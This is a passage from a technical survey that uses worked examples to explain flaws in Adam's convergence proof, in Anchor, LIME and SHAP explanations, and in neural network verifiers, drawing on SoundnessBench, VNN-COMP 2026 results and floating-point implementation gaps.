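Later results on Adam are compatible, though they seem to contradict each other. The positive results fix the problem first and then choose settings that suit it. For example, *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) proves that with a large β₂ Adam can converge for any β₁ below √β₂. Heilman and Mohanty instead fix the settings first. They prove that for every choice of β₁ and β₂ there is a problem on which the average regret does not vanish, even if all slopes are between 1 and 3 in size.

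In the example with slopes 3, −1, −1, using β₂ = 0.999 instead of 0.1 keeps √v close to 1.91 throughout, and the three moves add up to −0.52, which is the right direction. To make Adam fail with this setting too, Heilman and Mohanty make the large slope only slightly greater than 2. If it were exactly 2, the slopes would cancel and all points would be equally good, but Adam would still drift towards +1 because it shrinks the large gradient a little more than the small ones. Raising the slope to 2 + δ makes −1 the best point, but if δ is small enough, Adam still drifts towards +1.

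The resulting average regret is 2δ/3. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.999, δ has to be below about 0.00075, so the average regret in this family of examples is at most about 0.0005. That still disproves the guarantee, but regret this small would hardly matter to anyone who trains models.

*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) describes a sharp change from divergence to convergence as β₂ rises. The β₂ at which this happens depends on the problem and is higher for smaller batches. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020) assumes smooth functions with bounded gradients but does not require convexity. It shows only that Adam approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the global minimum. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) proves that convergence fails if the step size does not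 shrink to zero.

Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad. This is defensible, because people adopted Adam for its performance in experiments, and it still works. Kingma and Ba's theorem covered only convex functions, and they acknowledged that it did not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. People use a verifier for its guarantee, however, so good experimental results cannot make up for an error in its algorithm. For example, power iteration estimates how much a matrix can stretch a vector, but it approaches the answer from below. A verifier that treats the estimate as an upper bound is therefore unsound even if its code has no bugs.

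### Checking Anchor, LIME and SHAP with a solver

An explainer's claims are easier to test than a theorem about an optimizer. The explainer Anchor, like LIME and SHAP, treats the model as a black box, using only its outputs on sampled inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to those outputs and uses its coefficients as scores, whereas Anchor returns a set of features. Its developers describe an anchor as a rule that fixes the prediction "locally", so that changes to the other features "do not matter".

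A set of features is a weak abductive explanation if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. One solver call can check this. The formula for the call combines three conditions: the features in the set keep their values, the class is the one the model computes, and that class differs from the original prediction. Any solution is a counterexample to the explanation. If there is no solution, the features in the set are sufficient for the prediction.

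For the loan applicant (1, 1, 1), the solver finds a counterexample to the explanation {1}, namely (1, 0, 0), but none to {1, 2}. The check can treat the explainer as a black box, but it needs the model in logical form.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) implements this check in a tool called XPlainer and applies it to boosted trees. In a boosted tree model, many small decision trees each add a number to the score of a class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. XPlainer encodes every path through a tree as a rule in the formula.

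One example is a model that sorts animals into classes such as reptile and amphibian. For a pit viper, Anchor attributed the prediction "reptile" to four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad also has all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. XPlainer's corrected explanation has six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

The main experiment used five datasets: census income (adult), bad loans (lending), reoffending (recidivism and compas) and credit risk (german). For each one, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model with 50 trees per class and explained every distinct input. LIME requires the user to set the number of features it returns, so they used the size of a minimal explanation that XPlainer had already found. The table shows how often the features were insufficient, and the average size of Anchor's explanations before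 and after XPlainer corrected them.

| Dataset | Distinct inputs | LIME insufficient | Anchor insufficient | Anchor's mean size | Mean size after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

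Some of the remaining explanations were sufficient but contained unnecessary features. This was rare for Anchor (at most 1.7%) but reached 20.6% for LIME on compas. On german, only 0.1% of either tool's explanations were both sufficient and minimal. Lending is the exception, probably because one or two features decide most of that model's predictions. The checks took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average.

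There are two good objections to treating these results as damning. First, these tools are local and describe how the model behaves near the instance, whereas the solver searches the whole feature space. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves say it is therefore unsurprising that most of the explanations fail. Second, a single counterexample is enough for an explanation to fail, so one that holds for 99.9% of the inputs it covers fails just like one that holds for half of them.

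The other objection is that many of the inputs are impossible, so an explanation's failure on them is no reason to reject it. The solver can choose any combination of feature values, including an animal that has feathers and gives milk.

Later work partly answers both objections. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that the results were less negative on average when researchers excluded inputs that broke rules inferred from the data. It also cites work that estimated a significant probability of wrong predictions among the inputs an explanation covers. The solver check gave similar results for SHAP when researchers used its scores to select features. Marques-Silva concludes that such explainers are unlikely to help build trust even with realistic inputs.

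The percentages in the table are therefore best read as failures of a strict guarantee, and they probably overstate how often a user would meet a counterexample. But the toad is in the original dataset and is neither impossible nor rare. Someone who took Anchor's four features as the reason for the viper's classification would be wrong about the toad.

### What an exact SHAP score measures

SHAP usually approximates its scores, so a bad score might only be a bad approximation. The next dispute is about exact SHAP scores.

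SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are features. A rule called the characteristic function assigns a worth v(S) to each set S of features. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S. With m features, the score of feature i is

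Σ [|S|!(m − |S| − 1)!/m!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In words, one reveals the instance's feature values one at a time, records how much the average output changes when feature i's turn comes, and averages this change over all possible orders.

In the 2024 survey, Marques-Silva uses a model with three features: x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and x₃ is 0, 1 or 2. If x₁ = 1, the output is always 1/2. If x₁ = 0, the output is 9/2 for (0, 0, 1), 9/4 for (0, 1, 1) and 0 for everything else. The instance to explain is (1, 1, 2), with output 1/2. If an explanation has to guarantee exactly this output, the only abductive explanation is {1}, because changing the other features has no effect while x₁ = 1. Features 2 and 3 are therefore irrelevant, meaning that they appear in no abductive explanation.

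Assuming all twelve inputs are equally likely, the worth of each set is as follows.

| S | Inputs that agree with the instance on S | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 13/16 |
| {1} | 6 | 1/2 |
| {2} | 6 | 5/8 |
| {3} | 4 | 1/4 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 1/4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1/2 |

The weights are 1/3 when S has no features or two, and 1/6 when it has one. The score of feature 1 is

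(1/3)(1/2 − 13/16) + (1/6)(1/2 − 5/8) + (1/6)(1/2 − 1/4) + (1/3)(1/2 − 1/4) = 0.

The same calculation gives −0.0625 for feature 2 and −0.25 for feature 3, so both irrelevant features have nonzero scores while the only relevant feature has a score of zero. Feature 1 scores zero because revealing x₁ lowers the average in some orders and raises it in others, and the changes happen to cancel.

Irrelevant features can also have positive scores. For one classifier in Marques-Silva's 2023 paper, an irrelevant feature scores 0.083 and a relevant one scores zero. Another classifier predicts class 1 if feature 4 equals 1 and exactly two of features 1, 2 and 3 equal 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), which belongs to class 0, feature 4 is irrelevant because the values of the first three features alone determine the prediction. Yet feature 4 scores 0.17 and the others about −0.12 each, so the irrelevant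 feature appears to be the most important one.

Whether this is an error depends on what the scores are for. They are correct as averages. In the three-feature model, someone who learns only that x₃ = 2 can rule out the outputs 9/2 and 9/4, so the expected output falls from 13/16 to 1/4. The scores are therefore useful for explaining why this output is lower than average, but misleading as a guide to which features the output depends on for this instance, which is how people often read them. Researchers have described a score of zero as meaning that a feature makes no contribution, which is false in this example.

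In 2026, Marques-Silva traced the fault more precisely to the cooperative game that researchers chose, not to Shapley values themselves. The proposed replacement is a logic-based game inspired by measures of voting power. In the simplest version, a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the three-feature example, a set is worth 1 exactly when it contains feature 1, so feature 1 scores 1 and the others score 0. In the four-feature example, features 1, 2 and 3 score 1/3 each and feature 4 scores 0.

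This game gives irrelevant features a score of zero by design, so it suits anyone who already accepts abductive explanations as the standard. It also discards information, because a set of features that makes the prediction 99% certain gets no more value than one that gives no information about it. The counterexamples are a strong reason not to use SHAP scores to decide which features matter to a particular prediction, but they don't show that the averages are useless.

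Researchers have not agreed on which question an explanation should answer. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note that feature-based explanations have no agreed formal definition. They used a language model to examine 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation was supposed to achieve. The 11% figure is approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a small sample. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

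### Telling a wrong algorithm from a disputed definition

Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute. For disputes like these, that suggests writing the developers' own claim about their method as a formula and working through a small case by hand, so that bugs in the code can't affect the result. If the case meets the developers' assumptions but the result violates their formula, the algorithm is wrong. If the result satisfies their formula and violates only the critic's, the two sides disagree about the definition, and improving the algorithm or the code won't settle the dispute.

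Adam fails this test because its average regret does not go to zero on the slopes 3, −1, −1, which meet the conditions that Kingma and Ba set. Exact SHAP scores pass because they match their own formula, so the dispute about them is over the representation.

Anchor is harder to classify. The toad is a counterexample to the claim that the other features "do not matter", but the developers could reply that a toad is not "local" to a pit viper. To make the claim testable, they would have to say how far an input may be from the instance, or what share of inputs may break the rule. A solver could then check the rule within that distance, or a program could count the counterexamples. The same test applies to the dispute over PyXAI.

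## How neural networks are verified and how often verifiers err

A verifier's task is easier to define than an explainer's, because each property is either true or false of the network. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the precondition as a set C of allowed inputs and the postcondition as h(x) > 0, where h(x) is a number computed from the network's output for x. The verifier has to decide whether

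h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

For local robustness, C contains the inputs within ε of x₀ in every feature. If y is the correct class and fᵢ(x) is the network's score for class i, then

h(x) = min (f_y(x) − fᵢ(x)) over all classes i other than y.

This margin is positive exactly when y has the highest score. C usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so verifiers compute with whole sets of inputs.

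### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, layer by layer. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. For the upper bound, it does the opposite. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

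The loan network approves an applicant if ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5) is above zero. To check that an income and a property are enough for approval, we set x₁ = x₂ = 1 and let x₃ range over [0, 1]. The sum then lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the network always approves. If only the income is fixed, the sum lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the method can't prove that the network always approves. This is correct, because the network refuses (1, 0, 0).

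Interval propagation can also fail on a true property. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5.

The output is always 0.5, which is positive. But each ReLU lies in [0, 1], so the method puts their difference in [−1, 1] and the output in [−0.5, 1.5]. An output of −0.5 would require the first ReLU to be 0 while the second is 1, which is impossible because both receive the same x. The intervals don't record that connection, so they are correct but too wide. The method is therefore sound but incomplete.

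### Linear bounds

Linear bounds preserve such connections by bounding each unit with a linear function of the input instead of a constant. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the two units cancel and the output is exactly 0.5.

It gets harder when a unit's input z can be negative or positive, because the graph of ReLU bends at zero. If z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the verifier encloses the graph between two straight lines:

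αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Suppose that x in the example ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. To bound the output from below, the verifier uses the lower line for the ReLU it adds and the upper line for the ReLU it subtracts:

αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)x.

With α = 0, the bound is −0.5 at x = 1, no better than interval propagation. With α = 0.5, the bound is 0 everywhere, which is the best these lines can give but still not above zero. The bound therefore depends on the choice of slope. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes the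 lines one layer at a time until it has a bound in terms of the input.

Other verifiers, such as CORA and NNV, enclose the possible values in geometric shapes called zonotopes and star sets. A tighter enclosure generally takes longer to compute.

### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too wide, a verifier can split the input interval into pieces and bound the output on each one. If x lies in a piece [a, b] of [0, 1], each ReLU output in the example also lies in [a, b], so interval propagation gives the network's output a lower bound of 0.5 − (b − a). This bound is positive when the piece is narrower than 0.5, so splitting [0, 1] into such pieces is enough to prove that the output is positive.

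| Piece | Difference between the ReLUs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.4] | [−0.4, 0.4] | [0.1, 0.9] |
| [0.4, 0.8] | [−0.4, 0.4] | [0.1, 0.9] |
| [0.8, 1] | [−0.2, 0.2] | [0.3, 0.7] |

The output is positive on all three pieces, and together they cover [0, 1], so the property holds.

A verifier doesn't know in advance how small the pieces must be. Branch-and-bound keeps a list of unsolved pieces and repeats the following steps:

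1. Take a piece from the list and compute bounds for it.
2. If the lower bound on h is positive, discard the piece, because the property holds there.
3. If some input in the piece violates the property, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, split the piece in two and put both halves on the list.

An empty list means the property holds everywhere. In the example, halving [0, 1] gives two pieces with a lower bound of exactly 0, which is not enough. Halving them again gives four pieces with a lower bound of 0.25, which completes the proof.

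Splitting the input works well for networks with a few inputs, but splitting each pixel of a 28 by 28 image just once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, or about 10²³⁶. Verifiers of image networks usually split on a unit instead. If z is the unit's input, one branch assumes z ≥ 0, where ReLU(z) = z, and the other assumes z ≤ 0, where ReLU(z) = 0. If x ranges from −1 to 1 in the example, the output is x − x + 0.5 = 0.5 in the first branch and 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in the second, so one split proves the property, which the linear bounds alone could not do.

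The result is sound only if every step is correct. The program can produce a false proof if it computes a bound that is slightly too tight or loses a piece from its list.

### SMT, integer programming and NP-completeness

An SMT-style verifier such as NeuralSAT uses a true/false variable to represent whether each ReLU is on or off. It assigns some of these variables and checks whether any input is consistent with them and violates the property. If no such input exists, it records a rule that excludes this combination and tries another.

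Integer programming describes the network with linear inequalities and variables that must be 0 or 1. For y = ReLU(z) with z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the inequalities are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. If a = 1, they force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can then search for the smallest possible value of h. α,β-CROWN uses this method on some smaller networks.

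All of these methods can take exponential time. A network with n units that could be on or off has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 10⁹⁰. No known method avoids exponential time on every network, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks.

A benchmark in the 2026 competition called SAT ReLU shows why, because it turns logic problems into verification problems. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. This is a classic NP-complete problem. To translate it, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and represent this clause with the unit

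ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

When each input is 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all such units' outputs, so y₁ is 1 if every clause is true and at most 0 otherwise.

The network must also rule out inputs between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the formula. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so its sum over all variables can serve as a second output, y₂. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and every other problem in NP.

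The problem is also in NP. If we know which units are on and off at a violation, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and a linear programming solver can quickly find a violating input.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers have become much better on many practical networks. When researchers first published the ACAS Xu problems, solving one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Verifiers still fail on harder networks. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties for six image classifiers trained to be robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

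### Why a proof is harder to check than a violation

If a verifier reports a violation, it can supply the input that causes it, and anyone can check the report by running the network on that input. A reported proof covers every input in the set, so no single run can confirm it. The evidence for it consists of the bounds for every piece, of which there may be thousands. Some verifiers can record this evidence in a certificate, but the competition does not yet require one.

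The verifier ACT checks the bounds it computes for values inside a network by running the network on sampled inputs. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug, but passing this check doesn't show that the bounds hold for inputs that weren't sampled.

The usual safeguard is to compare verifiers. When they disagree in the competition, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. A valid counterexample shows that the other verifier's proof is wrong. If nobody finds a counterexample, the organisers count the proof as correct, even though it may be wrong.

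Zhou and colleagues recount that in a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. No participant found a counterexample to any of the properties. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the competition's vision transformer benchmark. The next best verifier, α,β-CROWN, reported 123, and nobody found a counterexample. The competition results can't show whether ACT is simply better at these networks.

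SobolBox is a clearer example of the problem. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a proof if none violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search could miss a violation. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, including nine in a benchmark of image-generating networks, where no other verifier proved more than eight properties.

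### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to expose false proofs without relying on a second verifier. They trained 26 small networks to make mistakes on chosen inputs, then tested whether verifiers still reported the networks as robust there.

For each network, Zhou and colleagues generated 20 random inputs with random labels. They planted a counterexample for ten of the inputs by changing every feature by 98% to 100% of the permitted ε and assigning the result the wrong label. The other ten were ordinary problems, included so that developers couldn't assume that every property was false.

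Most verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, so the planted ones also had to be hard to find. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random allowed input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that makes the network more likely to err. Zhou and colleagues trained each network to misclassify the planted inputs but correctly classify the inputs that PGD found.

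Two techniques made these conflicting aims compatible. Training stopped favouring the wrong class once that class's score was 0.01 ahead, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier to find. It also used the inputs that PGD had found in the last 300 rounds, not only the latest ones. In a trial on four kinds of network, no counterexample stayed hidden when training used only the latest inputs.

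After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked the networks using PGD, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and a collection of other attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On the two networks where the distance was measured, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs that the network classified correctly. The attacks had to find tiny misclassified areas within regions that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

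They then gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem. Any proof for one of the 206 problems had to be false.

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | Two with average pooling | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | Two with average pooling | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | Two with average pooling | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | Two with average pooling | 4 |
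| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh units, two vision transformers | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None | 0 |
| PyRAT | None | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because of the same bug. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average at each position. Both verifiers used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. If it moved by a different amount, the library computed bounds for the wrong layer and gave no warning. Comparing the two verifiers might not have revealed the bug, since they agreed on many of the false proofs. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

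The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because a verifier that runs out of time can't give a false proof. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved nothing on the networks with average pooling, even for the ordinary problems. Neither supported the vision transformers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested SoundnessBench itself by adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one test, they made the verifiers randomly discard some of the new pieces at each round of splitting. On four networks, the verifiers reported no false proofs until they discarded at least 38% of the new pieces, so a verifier that lost a third would have passed. A likely reason is that every split doubles the number of pieces, so a verifier that loses a third of them still has about 1.33 for every piece it split. The list keeps growing, and the verifier times out before it can report a proof. The benchmark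 can therefore show that a verifier is unsound, but it may miss serious bugs.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the main public comparison of neural network verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven verifiers, and in 2026 there were 13. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, on networks ranging from aircraft controllers to an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

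A verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and scores zero for a timeout or "unknown". Guessing therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right, assuming that the organisers detect every error. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100 points.

The rescaling weakens the penalty because a negative total counts as zero. NeuralSAT scored −3,270 on safeNLP, a benchmark of networks that classify sentences, but it lost only the 100 points available there and still came fourth overall.

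Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the regular track. The last column counts incorrect results and missing counterexamples together.

| Place | Verifier | Proofs credited | Violations credited | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
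| 5 | NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column doesn't measure unsoundness, because a verifier that reports a violation without a valid counterexample hasn't certified a faulty network as safe. It has failed to support its answer, but the violation may be real. Rounding can also make a counterexample fail the organisers' check, although the 2026 rules allow a small tolerance on the outputs.

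Agate is probably an example of this. Its developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples made them invalid. The counts fit this explanation. On safeNLP, the two best verifiers each found violations of 662 properties, and Agate received 661 penalties. On five other benchmarks, it received exactly as many penalties as there were known violations. But a verifier that falsely reported proofs for all those properties would have received the same penalties, so the totals don't show which error occurred.

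NeuralSAT and nnenum also made most of their errors on safeNLP (86 of 94 and 54 of 58, respectively). This suggests that each had one or two bugs that many similar problems triggered, not a general tendency to give wrong answers. NeuralSAT's other eight errors were on a new edition of SoundnessBench, as was the only error by α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark. The published totals don't show how many of these errors were false proofs.

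The table therefore can't be used to calculate how often verifiers give false proofs. Even if α,β-CROWN's one error was a false proof, its observed rate would be only one in 1,983. The true rate could be higher, because the organisers penalise a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

SAT ReLU gives better evidence, because its creator knew in advance that 50 of the formulas had a solution and 50 did not. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright each proved 50 properties, found 50 violations and made no errors. But the SAT ReLU networks have only one hidden layer, so they test only part of each verifier's code.

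Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude Code write the code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the methods described above, including bound propagation, star sets, integer programming and branch-and-bound. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, solved 1,378 problems and received 58 penalties.

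This is good evidence that AI can write a competitive verifier, but weaker evidence that Vibecheck is sound, since any false proofs could have gone undetected, as with other verifiers. Reassuringly, Vibecheck did not report more proofs than α,β-CROWN on any benchmark in the regular track, so its totals don't stand out as ACT's 200 proofs do. But α,β-CROWN had already won several competitions when SoundnessBench revealed its average-pooling bug, which appeared only in networks with an unusual layer setting.

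## The difference between the verified model and the deployed one

Even a verifier without bugs can give a guarantee that fails in use, because the network it analyses differs slightly from the deployed program. The verifier reads a file exported from a training framework such as PyTorch and usually treats the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed program computes with rounded numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware, and other code turns sensor readings or application forms into its inputs.

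Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the mismatch between the verified network and the running one. The embedding gap is the mismatch between real-world quantities, measured in units such as metres, and the numbers the network receives. They note that most publications on verification assume that a guarantee for the exported network also holds for the original.

### Exporting the network

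An ONNX file describes a network as a graph of operators, each of which turns arrays of numbers into other arrays. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying models, counts 193 operators. The exporter, the verifier and the program that runs the network all have to interpret these operators the same way.

It is hard to check that they do. Convolution, for example, slides a small grid of weights across an image. When Cordeiro and colleagues consulted the ONNX documentation in September 2024, its entry for convolution had no proper mathematical definition. It stated only that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Other entries referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for the details.

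A misreading can lead to false proofs, as with the average-pooling bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. If ONNX had a formal definition of average pooling, the library's developers could try to prove that their bounds match it. Without one, they can only compare their results with those of other software.

Many verifiers also translate the model themselves. CAISAR converts the file into a separate graph format that supports only some of the operators. Developers of other verifiers typically write a module by hand for each type of layer, even for layers as similar as ReLU and the absolute value.

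VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating properties, used to cause another mismatch. In version 1.0, a query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output, so anyone who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into a single ONNX file first. *VNN-LIB 2.0* points out that the verified file then differed from the deployed files.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, as a number with a limited count of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The double-precision format takes up 64 bits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵), but just above that only the even ones. There is no way to store 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer normally rounds it to 2⁵³. As a result,

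(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Both lines of arithmetic add the same three numbers, but in a different order. The result also depends on precision. In 32-bit single precision, which PyTorch and TensorFlow normally use, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

Every unit in a network computes a weighted sum, often a long one, and the ONNX file doesn't record the order of the additions. A GPU splits the work among many processors and may combine their partial results differently from one run to the next. The software may also merge two layers into one to save time, or choose a convolution algorithm based on the workload. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch and Keras let developers fix the choice of algorithm, but ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX files, does not.

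These differences are usually tiny and leave most decisions unchanged. The loan network's sum is at least 0.5 away from zero for all eight applicants, so an error of a millionth would not change any of the decisions. But a network with continuous inputs always has some inputs extremely close to the boundary between two classes, and a verifier has to be right about those too.

### Bounds that hold only for the real-valued network

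Szász and colleagues define two verification problems. The usual one is to prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the set D of allowed inputs, where f(x) is the correct class's margin in exact real arithmetic. For the other, let E be the deployment environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. Let r(x, E) be the set of all margins that the deployed network might produce for x. It is a set because a parallel program can give different outputs on different runs. The deployed problem is to prove that

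z ≥ 0 for every x in D that the computer can represent and every z in r(x, E).

A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs are correct for f, and practically sound if they are correct for r. Several verifiers achieve theoretical soundness through interval arithmetic, which rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up so the interval always contains the exact answer. The sum above shows why this isn't enough for practical soundness.

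| Order of operations | Interval after the first step | Final interval | Result when a program computes in this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] | [0, 2] | 0 |
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | 1 |

Both final intervals contain the exact answer, 1, so both are theoretically sound. But if the verifier cancels the large numbers first and the deployed program adds the 1 first, the verifier proves that the output is exactly 1 while the program outputs 0.

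Szász and colleagues prove that in any environment that uses standard floating-point numbers and allows every order of addition, there is some sum and some order for which interval arithmetic misses a result that the deployed program can produce. They also prove that if the verifier follows an order that gives the smallest possible deployed result, its lower bound holds for every other order too. In the table, adding the 1 first gives the smallest result, 0, and the interval for that order starts at 0.

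A practically sound verifier could therefore look for the worst order, but that order is hard to find. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, or by absolute value, doesn't always find it. Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard, as others have proved for the similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error. More advanced verifiers have the same weakness. On a plain sum, those that use linear bounds reduce to interval arithmetic, and those that use zonotopes get slightly wider intervals.

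Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would remove its rounding errors, but the proof would still be about f, not the deployed model.

### Which verifiers failed

To test this in practice, Szász and colleagues built classifiers for handwritten digits that behave differently in different environments. The behavior of one group of networks depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and that of three others depends on the order of addition. On a GPU with PyTorch, one network classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it received them one at a time, and 98.11% in batches of ten.

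Eight verifiers were tested on 100 images per network. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images as robust, because the network could misclassify almost all of them in some environment.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

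β-CROWN, which is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, failed the same tests on a CPU and a GPU, and in single and double precision. Szász and colleagues put the passes on the medium network down to luck, since none of these methods guarantees practical soundness.

The failures on the hard network are weaker evidence than the others. That network behaved normally in all eight environments tested, so a verifier that missed the problem had overlooked a possible order of operations that nobody observed. This limitation doesn't apply to the failures on precision, because those networks did misbehave at the precision they were built to react to.

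These results don't measure how often a certificate fails for a network that nobody has tampered with. They matter most to someone who relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

### How much ordinary networks vary

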